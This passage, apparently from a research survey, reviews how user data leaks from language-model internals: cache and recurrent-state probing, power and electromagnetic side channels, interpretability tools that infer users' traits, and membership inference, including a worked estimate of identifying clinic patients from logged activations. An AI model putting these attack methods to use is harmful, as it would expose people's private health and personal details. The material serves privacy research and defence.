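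Keeping users' caches separate is a more reliable protection, though *CachePrune* (2026) points out that it gives up much of the saving from caching. Microsoft does not share caches between Azure subscriptions. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes that this kind of separation only works between accounts, so customers of the same app, who share the app's account, could still probe each other's prompts. OpenAI advises developers to prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache key.

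### What a recurrent state reveals

Fu and colleagues tested how much an observer could learn from a small, coarse sample of a recurrent state. They took 8,192 numbers, less than 0.2% of the state, rounded each to eight bits, and kept only the number of ones among those bits. They trained simple classifiers on some invented people and tested them on others. Each classifier chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

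With IBM's small Granite model, the classifier identified a private fact from a person's conversation, which Fu and colleagues call the condition, 68.8% of the time in one run and 82.8% in another. It always identified the rule the model had to follow in its replies. When Fu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one bit, accuracy fell to around 52% for the condition and 90% for the rule. Which numbers the classifier used mattered more than how many, since it identified the condition 75% of the time from 32 well-chosen ones.

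Qwen3.5-2B gave similar results for the condition, 83.6% and 89.1%. The same sample also revealed a secret word 43.0% and 33.6% of the time. Fu and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the wording, which is much harder than choosing one of four known answers.

They also estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from unrounded numbers in the state. The average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median age.

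To see how long the information lasts, Fu and colleagues continued the Qwen conversations with harmless public text. After 24 more turns, the original classifier still identified the condition 42.2% of the time. In matching conversations with a different condition, it gave the original answer only 21.1% of the time. Each full conversation had fewer than 950 tokens, so the result doesn't show what would remain after hours of use. A classifier retrained on the later states might recover more.

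Information can remain in the recurrent state without affecting what the model does, so Fu and colleagues also tested its effect by transplanting states between conversations. The two conversations in each pair had the same public text but different rules for answering a later request. Before sending the request, they replaced one conversation's recurrent state with the other's and left its KV cache in place. In all 384 pairs, the model's scores moved toward the answer that fit the transplanted state. The average shift was 1.811 logits (scores before conversion to probabilities), which multiplies the odds of that answer against the original one by about six (e¹·⁸¹¹). After 24 public turns, the shift was still 1.587. Replacing a state with one copied from the same conversation changed nothing.

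### Measuring a state from outside

Reading a state changes how much power a chip uses. Fu and colleagues ran one step of Qwen's recurrent computation on a programmable chip and recorded the power. From these recordings, they identified the condition of 51 out of 64 new people, again from four options. This required physical access and many repeated measurements.

They also inferred age from the power readings of a shared A100 graphics processor. The model, another version of Granite, has many small subnetworks called experts and picks six of them for each token in each layer. The retained state influences these choices even when the new text is public. Fu and colleagues ran each private session in a batch with 15 copies of a known session. Any expert that only the private session needed meant extra work, so the batch finished later and the power dropped later. An account without special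 permissions could see this in the power readings for the whole processor. By comparing each private session with four known ones, the attacker could estimate the author's age:

| Method | Average error for 60 authors |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the median age | 11.33 years |
| Power readings, only the recurrent state private | 7.78 years |
| Power readings, whole private session retained | 9.64 years |

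Only the middle row isolates the recurrent state, because the KV cache could also have affected the result in the last row. The test in the last row is closer to a real service, but the attack does only slightly better than guessing. The attacker must also be able to add public text to someone else's session and run that session repeatedly beside known ones, which few services would probably allow.

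An attack on a small computer needs closer access. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Najeh Alhalawani and colleagues held a magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5's circuit board, directly below the processor, while the computer ran Llama-3.2-1B. They trained a neural network to estimate the model's final hidden state from the signal, using about 2,000 recordings of each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression".

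They used the estimated state to pick the model's next word from the whole vocabulary and were right 94.3% of the time. For words new to the network, the right one was among the top 100 candidates 67% of the time but never among the top five. Their decoder then turned the estimated states into prompts. Across 1,024 tests, the recovered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals, and 88.7% contained the sensitive word.

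The prompt test was easy because every prompt told the model to say "hello" and the sensitive word, so the hidden state used to produce that word contained most of what the attacker wanted. Alhalawani and colleagues also fixed the processor's speed and used a signal from the computer to align the recordings, conditions a real attacker could not count on. The experiment shows that a hidden state can leak without any access to the software, but not that someone could recover an ordinary medical question this way.

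### Deleting a fact from a state that is still in use

If a user deletes "Anna has lupus" from a conversation and carries on, the service has to remove the KV cache entries for those words and recompute the entries for everything that followed. Above the first layer, the keys and values of later tokens also depend on the deleted words. OpenAI's system does this recomputation for the new request, because text after a change no longer matches the cache. But according to OpenAI's documentation, "Changing a request does not necessarily discard an existing cache entry." The old entry can remain until it expires, and on the newest models developers can choose a minimum lifetime of 12 hours.

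A recurrent state has no separate entry to remove. If the service keeps using the state, the diagnosis may stay detectable and keep influencing the model's answers, even though the user can no longer see it in the conversation. Fu and colleagues recommend restricting access to the state as strictly as access to the prompt, and clearing or recomputing the state at the end of each session. To delete a fact mid-session, the service would have to rebuild the state from the edited text or from a copy saved before the fact appeared. A service that kept only the latest state, and not the text, would have to clear the whole state.

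## What activation-reading tools reveal about users

Researchers also read activations with interpretability tools to find out why a model behaves as it does. These tools use the same vectors as the attacks in earlier sections. Their output ranges from a single number to several paragraphs of English, and it can contain information about the person who wrote the prompt even if nobody was looking for any.

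### Probes

A linear probe converts an activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w contains one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. To build a probe for illness, a researcher collects activations from prompts by people who are ill and people who aren't, then adjusts w and b until the probabilities best fit the labels. Suppose "Anna has lupus" gives h = (0.6, 0.8), and training gives w = (3, −1) and b = 0. Then w · h + b = 1.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 1, and the probe estimates the probability of illness as σ(1), or about 73%.

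A single probe detects only the attribute it was built for, but scores from many probes together reveal more about the activation. Before σ is applied, each score gives a linear equation in the numbers of h, so 4,096 independent scores would be enough to solve for an activation of 4,096 numbers. Even 100 raw scores form a rough summary of the activation, and someone could later use them to train a classifier for an attribute that none of the original probes covered. Storing only each probe's yes-or-no result reveals much less.

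*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for four personal attributes in Llama-2-Chat-13B. The training data was 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations per attribute, with language models playing the users. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that a simple classifier could do about as well without any activations, by counting words and short letter sequences in the same conversations:

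| Attribute | Possible answers | Probe on activations | Classifier on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 96% |

Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can't establish that the model builds an internal representation of its user. This matters less for privacy, because someone who has only the activations can still use a probe to learn the attribute. Someone who already has the conversation gains almost nothing from the probe.

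The figures probably overstate how much a probe would reveal about real people, because the role-played users wrote in ways meant to display the attribute. Some of the cues also came from the language model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

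Few studies have measured how well probes recover real users' details. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes probes trained on conversation histories paired with the users' demographics. The probes generally did better than always guessing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers of Gemma and Llama.

A probe can also pick up a stereotype. According to *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), four models with 1 to 24 billion parameters formed associations with demographic groups when users mentioned only a name, an occupation or a preference. *What gives you away*, a forum post, tested smaller cues with 520 pairs of messages. Emoji shifted the gender probe's output in a consistent direction across all four models tested, and grammar did the same to the education probe's, though by different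 amounts. Emoji moved the gender probe more than twice as far in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. The same person can write with or without emoji, so a shift like this reflects writing style more than who the user is.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them:

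f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f contains the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training makes ĥ close to h while penalizing the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. For Anna's prompt, the strengths in f might be "autoimmune disease: 4.1, woman's first name: 2.7, medication: 1.9", with zeros for tens of thousands of other features.

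This is far more than one score. If 50 of 65,536 features are active, identifying which 50 takes

log₂ C(65,536, 50) ≈ 586 bits

and recording each strength with 8 bits adds another 400. The total of 986 bits has room for about 58 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Anyone with the autoencoder can also compute ĥ from a stored list of features and run an inversion method on it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many personal details this would recover. The labels themselves are usually broad, so they would more often reveal that someone asked about an illness than which drug they take.

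### Tools that answer in words

In Patchscopes, the simplest kind of verbalizer, the researcher writes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", replaces one of its hidden states with the vector under study, and lets the model finish the sentence. This requires no training if the model finishing the sentence also produced the vector, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* *LatentQA* trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers about them, so that it can answer new questions. The verbalizer's input can include the hidden states at every position.

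Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After an early layer, the program adds one activation v to the hidden state h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h, so the oracle can read activations from any layer. Training an oracle that reads Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU hours.

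One training task was to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the given activations. Predicting the preceding tokens is a form of inversion. Training on this task also made the oracles better at most of the other questions, so their skill at reading activations seems to come partly from practice at recovering text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could find a user's gender in Gemma models that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume the user was one gender but deny knowing it. The prompts never mentioned gender. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts was right 91% of the time with the best training settings and 65% with the next best. Before oracles, the most successful activation-reading method on this test used sparse-autoencoder features. The gender came from fine-tuning in all these tests, so they don't show how well an oracle would do on an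 ordinary user's messages.

Oracles can also recover facts the model learned in training. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name. Oracles reading the activations identified details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so an attacker who can query the model would do better to ask it.

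### Anthropic's natural language autoencoder

An oracle needs a question, and a person who doesn't suspect that a user is ill may never ask about illness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May, describes a system that doesn't need a question. A verbalizer takes one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

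Both parts start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation came from. They first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of ordinary text. The main stage of training then minimizes the average reconstruction error

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns to produce closer vectors from the descriptions it receives. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and learns to favour those that lead to smaller errors. No part of this formula rewards a description for being true or readable.

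Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations are at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the rebuilt ones are at 0.15 from the originals, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An FVE of 0.7 means that a rough copy of an activation can be rebuilt from its description, even after the activation is deleted. The copy is probably too inaccurate for token-by-token search, but a probe might still work on it. An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that the description contains 70% of the prompt.

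The descriptions mentioned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plot the scores for these traits but don't give the exact numbers. In the plots, scores on all their tests improved with training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. Opus 4.6's score on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers add that a language model given the full text would probably score high on all of these tests.

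*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides better evidence on real people. Bazzani and Mossing ran an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B on 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups and 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages, leaving out any text that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name the age group or native language, either from the text or from the autoencoder's descriptions of activations at several positions. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

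A writer's age and background help predict the next word, which is probably why a model's activations reflect them even if it was never trained to state them. A description of those activations can therefore contain a personal attribute that the user didn't mention and that the model would get wrong if asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone, so the tool is most useful to someone who has the activations but not the text.

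Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions also sometimes quote sentences from the prompt word for word. Training can encourage this because a quotation helps the reconstructor. To measure how much it helps, Bazzani and Mossing gave a reconstructor the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer that read 12 neighbouring activations instead of one quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. An 11-token quotation could include a full name and a diagnosis.

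Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a description can't reproduce a whole context longer than itself. But a description can be up to 500 tokens long, many questions to a chatbot are much shorter than that, and people can run the tool at many positions. For one measurement, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random positions per transcript, which can add up to 25,000 tokens of text about one conversation. Some of the transcripts came from real users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

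The table compares the most information that each kind of output could carry, using the same assumptions about vocabulary and precision as before:

| What someone keeps for one position | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| A probe's yes or no | 1 bit |
| A raw probe score stored with 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Fifty sparse-autoencoder features | about 986 bits |
| A 500-token description | about 8,500 bits |
| The activation itself, 4,096 numbers | 65,536 bits |

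English is predictable, so a real description contains far less than its limit.

### Reading the model or recovering the text

A verbalizer that correctly identifies a prompt as being about lupus may have read the model's interpretation of the prompt, or may only have recovered the word "lupus". Li and colleagues tested whether standard benchmarks can distinguish these cases. They compared a verbalizer trained with LatentQA's method to the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which received the original text instead of activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

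They also trained another copy of Llama to turn activations back into text, using 8.8 million web passages. They gave its output, mistakes included, to the ordinary Llama and asked the same questions:

| Question | Verbalizer, from activations | Llama, from the original text | Llama, from recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country of origin | 45% | 58% | 59% |
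| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's maker | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |

The verbalizer and the text-only model both averaged 64%. With Ministral, another model of similar size, the text-only version did better, scoring 68% against the verbalizer's 61%.

Interpretability researchers can't conclude from a verbalizer's correct answer on these benchmarks that the model under study had learned the fact, because the verbalizer could have recovered the name of the country and supplied the currency from its own training. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers do fabricate answers this way when they have learned something that the other model hasn't. The experiment doesn't prove that verbalizers normally work by recovering the text, and the verbalizer did better on both questions about athletes.

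The last two columns are the most worrying for privacy. They never differ by more than one percentage point, so the recovered text was practically as useful as the original for answering these questions. The recovered text evidently preserved names of people, places and products well enough. Staff whose organization lets them question a verbalizer may therefore learn much of what they would from reading the prompts, even if they never see one.

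A single activation revealed less. Li and colleagues used T5, the translation model that Dong and colleagues also used as a decoder, to recover text from one vector, then passed that text to Llama. This method did better than Patchscopes on three of the six questions, including the one on currencies (44% to 31%), but much worse on the other three.

Verbalizers work poorly on unrelated models. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered no more than 20% of any type of question correctly. Privately fine-tuning a public model gives less protection than using an unrelated one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes taking autoencoders for four public models and applying them, unchanged, to versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The autoencoders' descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions.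 Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for popular open models, so someone who obtains activations from a fine-tuned version may not need to train anything.

### False statements about users

A wrong description of an activation can harm the user. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about lupus because his sister has it, and an activation-reading tool outputs the description "the user is a woman with lupus." If the service stores the description with his account, an employee or another program may later treat it as a fact about him. He never wrote it, so he has no reason to look for it or ask for a correction.

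Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often make false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Themes were more reliable than details. One description of a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. In the lupus example, "a health question" would deserve more trust than the diagnosis, and the diagnosis more than a drug dose.

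Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model acting as judge had to rank a true summary of each conversation above close variants with one or two false claims. Denamganaï compared the judge's scores with real and shuffled evidence and reported the gain, which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the judge scored 50% with shuffled evidence, a gain of 12% would mean it scored 56% with real evidence.

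The judge's gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it had only the autoencoder's descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the transcript. With an Activation Oracle's answers, the gain was 19%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. This combination is bad for privacy because a description may be specific enough to link to a person's conversation but too unreliable to trust about what the person said.

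A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions. It eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder, but judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

Descriptions can also correctly report a model's mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, starting before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the problem to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. The descriptions helped them find the fault, but a log of the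 descriptions would have recorded a baseless guess about the user's background. The conversation also concerned suicide and self-harm, so the guess would have been stored alongside very sensitive information.

People who use these tools can catch some errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and they check doubtful ones against the original text. Recurrence wouldn't have helped in the Russian case, because the wrong guess recurred throughout the conversation. Checking the text works only if the service still has it, so if a service deleted prompts for privacy but kept the descriptions, nobody could verify the claims in them.

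Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. The short stage avoids most of that vagueness, but specific, accurate claims also reveal the most about a user, so this kind of training increases the harm from true statements while reducing the harm from false ones.

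### Information that a verbalizer leaves out

A verbalizer may fail to mention something that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these models. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become especially good at finding "leaf", but it became worse:

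| What the oracle's training activations came from | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for models that were trained only on the word game and that give hints. A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the changes that fine-tuning had made to the oracle's middle layers, the oracle again gave the right word a higher probability. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the oracle not to report information it had taken in.

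The experiment used five words and one model, so the effect may not extend to personal data. If it does, a company that trains an oracle on activations from its medical chatbot could end up with a tool that rarely mentions illness. An employee might then search stored activations for health information, find none, and wrongly conclude that the activations are safe to share. Training an oracle not to mention health would also leave the information in the activations, and anyone with access to them could look for it with a different tool.

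## Testing whether a known text or person is in the data

Membership inference tests whether someone else's data includes a text the observer already has. A newspaper may want to know whether a company trained a model on its articles, or an employer may want to know whether a clinic's chatbot ever received the sentence "Anna Lindqvist has lupus". These two tasks need different evidence. The newspaper has to detect the faint trace that one article left in billions of weights. The employer's task is much easier if they have obtained the chatbot's stored activations, because they can compare those with the activations the sentence produces. The term also covers tests of whether a company used someone's conversation to train a probe or another monitor.

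### Traces of training in a model

The oldest attack on language models uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better, so the attacker guesses that a text was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. But a cliché has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Better attacks therefore subtract the loss of a reference model that did not train on the text.

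Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is more useful for accusations about a single text. It is the share of members the attack correctly flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, say, 1% of non-members. Random guessing would flag 1% of members at that false-positive rate.

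Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, looked for membership in the activations instead. They ran each text through the model and averaged the hidden states over its n tokens at every layer l:

A_l(x) = (1/n) Σ a_l(t_j)

They then trained one classifier per layer on the averages for known members and non-members, and reported the result from the best layer. They call these classifiers linear probes, although the classifiers are small neural networks. On WikiMIA, a standard collection of Wikipedia passages, LUMIA reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.839 for a method based on the least likely tokens in each text.

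*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Its classifier measures how these patterns change from layer to layer and when the attacker drops or replaces a few tokens. On a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, at a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 87.9% of the WikiMIA texts that were in the training data, compared with 4.8% for the loss attack.

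### Detecting the date instead

WikiMIA's members come from pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how to tell the two groups apart without using the language model. They labeled a passage a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, this identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack at the time. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%. *SoK* (2024) reports the same problem in every released dataset whose compilers had collected the two groups after the model's training. The most useful words for telling the groups apart were mainly years.

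Narrowing the gap in dates can still leave clear differences in wording between members and non-members. In one dataset, the members were scientific papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template.

LUMIA scored an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, but its comparison lists 0.987 for methods that never query the model, so the score is hardly evidence of membership. On some other datasets where members and non-members differ in date, LUMIA beat such methods by much more, for example 0.93 to 0.684 on scientific papers. But hidden states represent a text's subject and period well, so a classifier that reads them may be better at dating texts than one that counts words. A good control would train the same classifier on activations from a model that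 had seen neither group. If it did just as well, the signal would have to come from the texts.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also used MIMIR, a collection that takes members and non-members from the same sources but removes non-members that share too many phrases with the training data. Their scores rose as this filter became stricter. A strict filter leaves non-members with unusual wording, so the higher scores may partly reflect wording rather than membership. With the most lenient filter, LUMIA's AUC was about 0.58 on medical papers and on Hacker News forum posts. These figures are probably still slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of dozens of layers after seeing the results. They report no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates.

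AttenMIA's results on MIMIR are higher, from about 0.7 on forum posts to 0.99 or more on computer code, but the comparison includes no classifier that works without the model. The explanation for these results is also unsettled, because Zaree and colleagues write in one place that members' attention patterns shift more than non-members' when tokens change, and in another that they shift less.

### What remains in cleaner tests

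A fairer test needs two groups of texts that differ only in whether the model trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds these groups from partly trained Pythia models, whose training data was shuffled. Texts the model had already trained on count as members, and texts from later in the training order count as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model did no better than chance, as expected if the groups are otherwise alike. None of the six attacks did better than chance either, as measured by AUC on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

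In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the groups by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, and curated maths problems were the easiest texts to detect. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the best attack's margin over chance.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that these attacks get weak results because a model trained only once on each text may keep little trace of it, and because many texts outside a huge training set closely resemble some text in it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the attacks were also too weak. They trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA, an attack that compares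 the target with many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. It rose from 0.573 to 0.797 when they trained one model on its data ten times instead of once.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. Someone can therefore learn that a text was in the training data without being able to extract it from the model.

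The best-controlled experiment so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer publishes its training data in order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. As a reference, they used the published model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. They scored each document by the difference between its average log-probability under the two models.

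For documents new to the model and inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate the attack caught only 3.8% of members of the training data. If a regulator screened 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 998.

| Test | Difference between members and non-members | Evidence used | Members caught at 1% false positives |
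|---|---|---|---|
| Zaree and colleagues, WikiMIA | Before 2017 or after 2023 | Loss | 4.8% |
| Zaree and colleagues, WikiMIA | Before 2017 or after 2023 | Attention patterns | 87.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, Pythia 2.8B | Position in a shuffled order | Loss | 0.7% |
| Banaei and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | Coin flip | Outputs of the target model alone | At most 1.6% |
| Banaei and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | Coin flip | Comparison with the near-identical model | 3.8% |

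Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition also makes detection easier. The attack caught roughly 79% of papers that the model had seen eight times, though this estimate rests on only about 100 pairs. After the model was further trained to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained.

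A person or publisher usually has more than one text, and combining them makes detection much easier. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, or 87 when they used an earlier published version of the model as the reference. Such a test can fail badly without suitable comparison texts that the model did not train on, because training on some scientific papers makes a model better at predicting others. When the team compared 13 papers the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

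*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests whether an entity, rather than a particular text, is in the data by querying the model. It notes that outsiders rarely get access to the internal activations of commercial services. The provider has that access, and anyone who downloads an open model can read that model's activations.

Nobody seems to have run LUMIA or AttenMIA on texts randomly assigned to be in or out of the training data, so it is still unclear whether activations reveal more than outputs do about training. Banaei and colleagues did not test activations, but they plan to release their model and documents. Researchers could then use the model for this controlled test.

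### Checking a guess against stored activations

Nobody seems to have published a test of membership in a log of hidden states, so the reasoning and arithmetic in this part are our own, based on how the models work.

An observer who knows the weights runs the candidate text through the model up to the layer that the stored vectors came from, then compares the result with each of them. Different prompts almost never produce the same vector, so a match within rounding error practically proves that the text is in the log. Each guess takes one forward pass to check. Comparing two vectors of 4,096 numbers takes so little computation that the observer can check a guess against a large log with little extra work.

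Now suppose a clinic's booking system always sends the model a sentence of the form "[name] has [condition] and needs an appointment", and the log keeps only the hidden state at the last position. The observer has a list of 10,000 local names and 100 conditions, which gives

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000

candidate sentences and as many forward passes. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. If each sentence has 10 tokens, the whole search takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in under half an hour, and the results would apply to every patient in the log.

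Token-by-token search can't do this because it needs the earlier states, which the log lacks. Without them to narrow the search, there are about 10⁵¹ possible 10-token texts. Guess-and-check needs only the last state because it tests whole sentences, and the template and the two lists narrow the search to a million possibilities.

If the log had states at every position, the observer could find the name first and then the condition, in at most 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 passes for one patient. With only the last state, the observer has to test names and conditions together, which takes up to 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 passes. Adding a blank for one of 1,000 drugs raises the total to a billion passes, or about 18 days on the same processor.

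The observer also has to know all the text that came before the stored position. If the provider's hidden instructions include the date and the observer knows only the year, the search takes 365 times as many passes through the model. A single unexpected space can make the right guess fail. Finding no match rules out only the exact text the observer tried, so the person may still be in the log under a different wording.

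False alarms are much less of a problem with hidden states than with training data. An attack with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false matches in a million guesses. With exact hidden states and a strict threshold, the observer should expect almost none. Coarse rounding or added noise would make this less certain.

The same check works on sentence embeddings if the observer can query the encoder, even without its weights. At the 2023 price Morris and colleagues calculated, embedding a million 70-token texts would cost about $7. The observer must first know which encoder the service uses. Raelijohn and colleagues list membership inference in vector databases among the attacks that become possible once someone has identified the encoder.

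### Monitors trained on users' activations

If a company trains a probe on activations from conversations about suicide, learning that someone's message was among the positive examples reveals something very private. Nobody seems to have measured how well an attacker could learn this from a probe.

The closest published work concerns steering vectors, which developers compute from the activations of example texts and add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a membership attack on vectors computed from private examples. The usual attacks work less well here because the model never trains on these examples, so its loss on them doesn't fall. The attacker instead inserts an example about made-up entities, then checks whether the model's answers favour it.

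There is a mathematical reason to expect some leakage from probes. For a linear probe of the kind described earlier, trained with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, the best weights satisfy

w = (1/λ) Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i

where h_i is the activation of training example i, y_i is its label (1 or 0), and p_i is the probability the probe gives it. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of the users' activations, and the examples the probe fits worst count the most. If the only training example were "Anna has lupus", with h = (0.6, 0.8), then w would point in exactly that direction. With 100,000 examples, any one of them would usually be very hard to pick out.

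Small training sets are also riskier because probes overfit them more easily. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labels if it has fewer than 4,096 training examples and only a weak regularization penalty. It would then be more confident about its training examples than about new ones, and an attacker with the candidate text, the model and the probe could look for that difference.

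Research on classifiers in general suggests that careful training removes much of this risk. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA loses most of its advantage when developers prevent overfitting or build on a model that has already learned useful features. When members are rare, LiRA's precision, the share of examples it identifies as members that really are, also falls well below the near-perfect figures reported earlier. Probes already build on a trained model's features, so a well-regularized probe trained on many examples probably leaks little. A probe retrained every week on a few hundred flagged conversations could leak considerably more, especially if an attacker can compare one week's weights with the next.

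## Protecting activations by adding noise or scrambling them

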